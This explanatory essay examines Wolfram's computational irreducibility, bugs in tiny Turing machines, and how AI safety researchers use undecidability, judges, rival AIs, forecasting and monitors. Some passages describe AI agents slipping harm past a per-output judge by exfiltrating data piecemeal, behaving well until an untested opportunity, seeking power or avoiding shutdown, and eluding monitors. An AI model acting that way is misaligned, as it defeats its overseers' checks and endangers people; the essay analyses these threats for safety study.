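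*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) proves that a transformer can simulate *t* steps of a Turing machine with *t* intermediate tokens. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives a construction in which each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction its head moved in one step. The network can work out what is on the tape from the earlier tokens, and so determine the next step. The number of layers it needs grows only with the logarithm of the longest run, so doubling the running time adds a fixed number of layers.

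The time-limited version of Turing's argument therefore applies to these idealised transformers. No single method can use far fewer than *t* steps to predict, for every prompt, the transformer's result after *t* tokens. The theorems show only that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them.

Wolfram's remark about shallow computation fits the reasoning models and agents of 2025 and 2026 much less well. Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate text before they answer. Agents repeatedly run programs, read the results and choose the next action. Each token still comes from a single pass, but the system makes many thousands of passes, and later passes depend on the results of earlier ones. An agent that can write and run programs can also run rule 30 for a million steps.

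Wolfram has continued to stress the limits of language models. In *Making Wolfram Tech Available as a Foundation Tool for LLM Systems* (February 2026), he wrote that what they do is "not about deep computation". He had a commercial reason to emphasise this limit, because he was launching products that let the models call his company's software. Those products also remove the limit, since a model connected to them can carry out irreducible computations. In *What's the Future for Pure Math Research in the Age of AI?* (2026), Wolfram acknowledged the many headlines about AI systems solving mathematical problems but still distinguished what modern AI does from "pure computation". He thought AI was most useful in mathematics for drawing on the ideas in millions of papers and books.

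A long computation is not necessarily irreducible. Turing machine 378 in Wolfram's census takes exponentially many steps to return its input unchanged. Reasoning models and agents can do irreducible computation, but the length of their work alone does not show that they do.

### Bugs in very small programs

Wolfram's most concrete evidence about tests and guarantees came in July 2026. Wolfram, in *Towards a Theory of Bugs*, looked for Turing machines that add 1 to a number, using the same arrangement as in his census, where a machine starts and stops at the right-hand end of a binary number. Some machines do the job perfectly for a while and then fail:

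| Machine | Correct for | First failure | Correct answer | Machine's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three states | 0 to 6 | 7 (111) | 8 (1000) | 9 (1001) |
| Three states | 0 to 14 | 15 (1111) | 16 (10000) | 20 (10100) |
| Four states | 0 to 62 | 63 (111111) | 64 (1000000) | 72 (1001000) |

The first machine normally sweeps left, carrying a 1 where necessary, and then returns to the right without changing anything. When the input ends in 111, its head makes extra moves on the way back and writes wrong digits. It therefore fails on 7, 15, 23 and every other number one less than a multiple of 8. The second machine fails on every number one less than a multiple of 16.

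Among the machines that eventually fail, the latest first failure is at input 3 for machines with two states, 15 for three and 63 for four, so each extra state means testing about four times as many inputs. Wolfram expects no useful limit on the testing needed for programs in general, because failures can be arbitrarily rare. Some other small machines in his collection give only even answers until input 32, where the answer is 9, and others work normally until input 151, where they enter an endless loop.

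These examples support his claim about tests but offer little support for his claim about irreducibility. Each of the first two machines fails according to a short, exact rule, so its failures are easy to predict once somebody has studied the mechanism. Random testing would also catch them quickly. The second machine fails on one input in sixteen, so the chance that a hundred random inputs would all miss the fault is well under 1%.

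Wolfram also shows that seventeen of the two-state machines compute *n* + 1 correctly for every input. They fall into three classes, and he gives formal proofs that cover all three. A simple design shows how such a proof can work. The machine starts in a "carry" state. If it reads a 1, it writes 0 and moves left, still carrying. If it reads a 0, it writes 1 and switches to a "return" state, in which it moves right over the 0s until it leaves the number.

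We need to show that the machine turns a 0 followed by *m* 1s into a 1 followed by *m* 0s, which is what adding 1 requires. If *m* is zero, the machine changes the last 0 to 1 and stops. Now suppose it works for some *m*. Given *m* + 1 ones, it first changes the last 1 to 0 and moves left, where it faces *m* ones. By assumption it handles those correctly, and on its way out it passes over the extra 0 without changing it. So it also works for *m* + 1, and therefore for every *m*, which means this finite argument covers infinitely many inputs.

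A guarantee is sometimes possible even when the behaviour looks complicated. Wolfram searched for cellular automata that turn a block of *n* cells into a block of 2*n*. Some first fail at *n* = 14, 24 or 32. One produces intricate patterns and shows no failure up to 100,000, but he has no proof that it never will. For another, he argues that the automaton must eventually settle down with the right answer. Its pattern has a white edge that can only stay still or move left, so the pattern can't spread. The edge would stop eroding the irregular region inside it only if that region died out, which it can't.

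Wolfram treats such cases as pockets of reducibility and doubts that they extend to programs that do anything "computationally significant". He asks why we would run a program if we could foresee everything it will do. But we can prove that a program multiplies correctly and still have to run it to find the product of two long numbers, because we can prove how the answer relates to the input without knowing the answer.

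Wolfram is much less hopeful about guarantees for neural networks. His *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* had already connected machine learning with irreducibility in 2024. In the essay on bugs, he writes that training puts together "lumps of irreducible computation" that seem to meet the training objective, usually without forming a mechanism that people can understand. He compares the result to trained wild animals and says nobody can be sure of anything about them. He says that the best practical protection against bugs in ordinary programs is to see in detail what the program is doing, but that this will be very hard in a realistic neural network.

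This is hard to reconcile with his 2023 statement that a single-pass network cannot show irreducibility, unless "irreducible" now also covers a fixed calculation that has no simpler description. That meaning is looser than the one about work growing with the number of steps. The comparison with animals does not depend on it. Training selects networks by their performance on a finite set of examples, and the machine that is right from 0 to 14 would pass any test drawn from those numbers. But Wolfram found his machines by searching all the tiny ones, so they are weak evidence of how often a large trained network will fail in this way.

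## How AI safety writers use and dispute the argument

Some AI safety researchers reach conclusions close to Wolfram's by starting from undecidability instead of irreducibility. This lets them use proved theorems, but those theorems show only that no single method works for all programs. The researchers disagree about what the theorems imply for AIs that people might build.

### Guarantees built into the design

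Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, assume a "judge" program that decides whether an AI's output is acceptable for a given input. By Rice's theorem, no verifier program can determine, for every AI model, whether the judge would accept the model's output on every input. They illustrate the problem with a model that runs a copy of the verifier on itself. If the verifier classifies the model as aligned, the model produces an output that the judge rejects.

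Because the theorem is about arbitrary models, Melo and colleagues recommend building models for which a proof exists, rather than concluding that safe AI is impossible. Developers would start with a few components that provably have the desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. An ordinary neural network, for example, provably always finishes running, because it has finitely many layers and each layer performs a fixed number of operations.

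One proposal for models that always finish is to run a judge on each output before releasing it, and to return a fixed, acceptable output if the judge rejects it. This guarantees an acceptable output however complicated the model is, and nobody needs to predict what the model will produce. An agent that calls a model repeatedly might never stop, so the proposal adds a step counter or another mechanism that forces the agent into a final state.

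They argue that once a system is certain to halt, its other properties, including its alignment, become decidable. This is true only if the length of its inputs is also limited. A program that tests only the *n*th candidate integer solution to a polynomial equation halts on every input *n*, but no general method can tell, for every such equation, whether the program will ever report a solution. With a length limit, there are finitely many inputs to check, but usually far too many. At eight bits per character, the number of possible thousand-character prompts has more than 2,400 digits.

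Melo and colleagues acknowledge that halting does not make a system aligned and that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge. A judge that examines one output at a time could also miss harm that builds up over many steps, such as an agent copying out a confidential database one harmless-looking line at a time.

### Rival AIs as a safeguard

In *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025), Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues argue that full alignment with human values is mathematically impossible. They reason that a generally intelligent AI must be a universal system, so by Gödel's theorem any formal framework for reasoning about it will leave some true statements unproved. The AI will therefore have to settle some questions by rules of thumb, with unpredictable results. In their view, adding controls only creates a larger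 system with the same limitation.

Some AI safety writers describe an AI agent that simulates a given Turing machine and whose answers settle down only if that machine halts. No program can therefore tell, for every agent, whether its answers will settle down. The writers extend this result to any language-model agent, but that does not follow, because a particular agent may be easy to analyse. They also treat the lack of a proof of alignment as proof of misalignment, but an AI could behave well on every input even if nobody could prove it would.

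Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues regard misalignment as inevitable, so they propose to make use of it. They want AIs with different goals to compete, so that some can counter others and none dominates. They argue that if the AIs are independent, the probability of all of them turning harmful at once falls exponentially as their number grows.

Suppose each of five AIs has a 10% chance of turning harmful. If these chances are independent, the probability that all five do so is 1 in 100,000. But if there is a 1% chance that a shared flaw, perhaps from similar training data, turns them all harmful, that probability can't fall below 1% however many AIs we add. Even if the chances are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one of the five turns harmful, and this rises with each AI added. The proposal therefore depends on whether the other AIs can stop the harmful one.

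Their experiments did not test that. The researchers had language models debate topics such as euthanasia, universal basic income and the exploitation of the Earth. In one set of debates, a human provocateur challenged proprietary models, including ChatGPT, Grok and LLaMA. In the other, two open models, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama, acted as provocateurs in debates with other open models. The researchers tracked changes of opinion by measuring shifts in the meaning, tone and complexity of each model's comments.

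The proprietary models rarely changed their positions, and their comments on a topic formed at most five clusters of similar meaning. The open models shifted more often and formed more than twelve clusters. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues see this variety as a source of resilience. But the two groups faced different provocateurs, so the contrast may not come from the models themselves. The study also measured what models wrote in debates, not whether they could stop each other from acting.

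Some of the results are evidence against the models' independence. In both groups, the models agreed more often than they disagreed, and the researchers suggest that shared training data may explain some of the similarities. Two of the open models, qwen and dolphin-phi, agreed strongly with the provocateurs, which matters because an AI that can persuade others can spread its failures to them.

Each agent's chance of failure may also rise as the group grows, because agents might check less carefully if they expect others to check. The calculation above uses 10% for every group size.

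### Programs designed for proof

The distinction between arbitrary and purpose-built programs also provides a general objection to impossibility arguments about AI. Programmers can often prove important facts about a program's output before they run it, as with Wolfram's machines that add 1. For example, a sorting program that inserts each item in turn into its place among those already sorted must produce an ordered list.

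Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a particular program meets a stated specification, also works for programs much larger than a sorting routine. In 2009, researchers in Australia proved that the code of seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. They later proved that programs running on it cannot change data they have no permission to change. This guarantee depends on the hardware working properly but not on what the programs compute, which could be rule 30 or anything else. seL4 is therefore a good counterexample to Wolfram's doubt that guarantees can extend to programs that do anything "computationally significant".

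The best reply is that safety is much harder to specify than order or access to data. Even a specification for sorting must require the output to contain exactly the items in the input, because otherwise a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. Harm involves people and events outside the computer, so proving that an AI will not harm anyone would require a mathematical model of everything its actions might affect. If those surroundings are irreducible or unfamiliar, the model may be wrong even if the proof is correct.

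This reply limits what developers can prove, but they might still prove useful things, such as that an agent cannot send data outside a certain network or spend more than a fixed sum. How much protection this gives depends on how much of the possible harm would require the agent to do one of those things.

### Knowing the result but not the moves

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that people cannot consistently predict the specific actions of an AI smarter than they are, even if they know its final goals. He reasoned that if they could always predict its decisions, they could make the same decisions themselves, and the AI would not be smarter than they are.

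Even when we can't predict an agent's actions, we can sometimes predict the result. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, gave a well-known example in his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*. If Garry Kasparov plays chess against an unknown amateur, we can't predict Kasparov's moves without playing as well as he does, but we can be confident that he will win.

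The prediction is possible because Kasparov chooses moves that lead towards a win. If the amateur does something unexpected, Kasparov changes his plan and the likely result stays the same. We only need to know that he is trying to win and that he plays much better than his opponent. Much like Israeli and Goldenfeld's coarse rules, this prediction takes little computation even though the process is complicated, but it depends on the player's purpose rather than on an exact mathematical relation.

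This sort of predictability is not necessarily reassuring. If an AI is far more capable than people and pursues something incompatible with their survival, the same reasoning suggests that people will lose, even if nobody can say how. MIRI (2025) reports that Yudkowsky objects to the phrase "AI risk" on the grounds that nobody would speak of "asteroid risk" if an asteroid were heading straight for Earth.

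Someone defending Wolfram could answer that chess is unusually well suited to this kind of prediction. The rules are fixed, everyone knows what each player wants, and a game can end in only three ways. Developers may not know what a trained AI is aiming for, or whether it has any stable aim. A forecast that it will complete its task also leaves out the side effects, just as a forecast that Kasparov will win leaves out which pieces he will lose.

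Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussed the danger from AI for more than four hours on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk in November 2024. According to the podcast's summary, *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024), Yudkowsky argued that advanced AIs threaten humanity because they are hard to align and may develop goals that diverge from human values. Wolfram accepted there might be risks but questioned whether AIs would necessarily become goal-directed in the way Yudkowsky fears.

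A listener's account on the forum LessWrong, *thoughts after the wolfram and yudkowsky discussion*, describes how Wolfram and Yudkowsky gradually found a question they could both address. Wolfram considered how accidental quirks of machine learning might leave an AI with at least one goal that nobody intended, then asked whether an arbitrary goal would, on average, be lethal. He compared possible goals to possible mollusc shells, each of which ends up with some place in the environment. Yudkowsky thinks that most goals become lethal when a sufficiently capable AI pursues them, because gaining resources and removing threats would help with almost any goal.

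Wolfram brought up irreducibility repeatedly. One commenter on the LessWrong account doubted that it made any difference to Yudkowsky's argument, and this seems right. Yudkowsky claims to foresee the outcome of a powerful AI's actions, but not the actions themselves. Irreducibility would undermine his forecast only if it also made the outcome unpredictable, which depends on whether the AI steers towards a goal.

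Unpredictability may also worry Wolfram less than it worries others. A blogger's note on his discussion with Yudkowsky, *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk [Machine Learning Street Talk]* (2024), reports him saying that he has long been used to computers being smarter than he is, and that he thinks the universe is smarter too.

By the end, according to another commenter, Wolfram said he "could be convinced" and understood Yudkowsky's point better. But he still did not share Yudkowsky's intuition that a capable AI with an arbitrary goal would kill everyone, and he asked him to make his rough calculations more rigorous. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about goals, so a proof that AIs are computationally irreducible would not settle it.

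### Forecasting rare behaviour

Developers may also be able to estimate how often an AI will misbehave without knowing when it will do so. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used tests on a few hundred queries to try to predict failures among tens of thousands. A query that looks harmless in one test may still have a small chance of producing a bad answer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so researchers can calculate the chance of a particular harmful answer directly, even if it is one in a hundred million.

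Jones and colleagues then looked at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. Suppose the riskiest query in a hundred has a 1 in 10⁸ chance of producing the harmful answer, and the riskiest in a thousand has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has halved, and they assume it will halve again with each further tenfold increase in queries, so they would forecast 1 in 100 for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and 1 in 10 for the riskiest of 100,000. In practice, they fitted this trend to the ten riskiest test queries.

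For the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all meant to extract instructions for making that substance. The researchers tested four versions of Anthropic's Claude. They also generated 100,000 system prompts, which are standing instructions that set up a model for a particular job. In that experiment, they gave a model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself or important information elsewhere. For comparison, they used a simpler method that fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries.

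| Forecast | Average error, in powers of ten | Error of the simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the harmful answer for the riskiest query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries likely to produce a key harmful word | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

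An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, so these estimates are rough, but they improve with more test data. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of the misuse cases. Across all test sizes, they underestimated the highest risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. An underestimate could persuade a developer to release an unsafe model.

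Small risks also add up. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

These forecasts avoid the problem of irreducibility because they do not require working out what the model will do on each future query. But they assume that future queries will resemble the test queries. Attackers may change their methods, and users may find new uses for a model, but Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when queries change. The deployments they simulated were at most a thousand times the size of the tests, whereas real systems receive billions of queries a day. The questions about misaligned choices were also artificial, and a model's answers to them may not match its behaviour as an agent.

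The main assumption fails in Wolfram's example of an unprecedented seismic event, and it fails for an AI that behaves well until it gets an opportunity that never came up in testing. Someone also has to decide which behaviour to measure, so the method gives no warning of a kind of failure nobody has thought of.

### Irreducibility or ignorance

An AI may surprise people who know exactly how it works if running it is the quickest way to find out what it will do, as with Rule 30. An AI can also surprise people because they don't know what training has produced, even if its mechanism is very simple. For example, a network trained to recognise wolves in photographs might learn to look for snow instead. Its users would be surprised when it labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf, but anybody who knew what it had learned could have predicted the mistake. Better explanations can remove this second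 kind of surprise but not the first, because they can't provide a shortcut where none exists.

Researchers who cannot explain what a network has learned may not know why they cannot. There may be no short explanation, as Wolfram suspects, or there may be simple mechanisms that they lack the tools to find.

Partial explanations may be enough for some safety purposes. A monitor that reads an agent's internal activity can follow the agent as it works and block a dangerous action before it takes effect, so it needs no shortcut for predicting the whole run in advance. But it must detect the danger in time, which is harder if the agent acts quickly or if its plan is unlike anything the monitor's designers expected.
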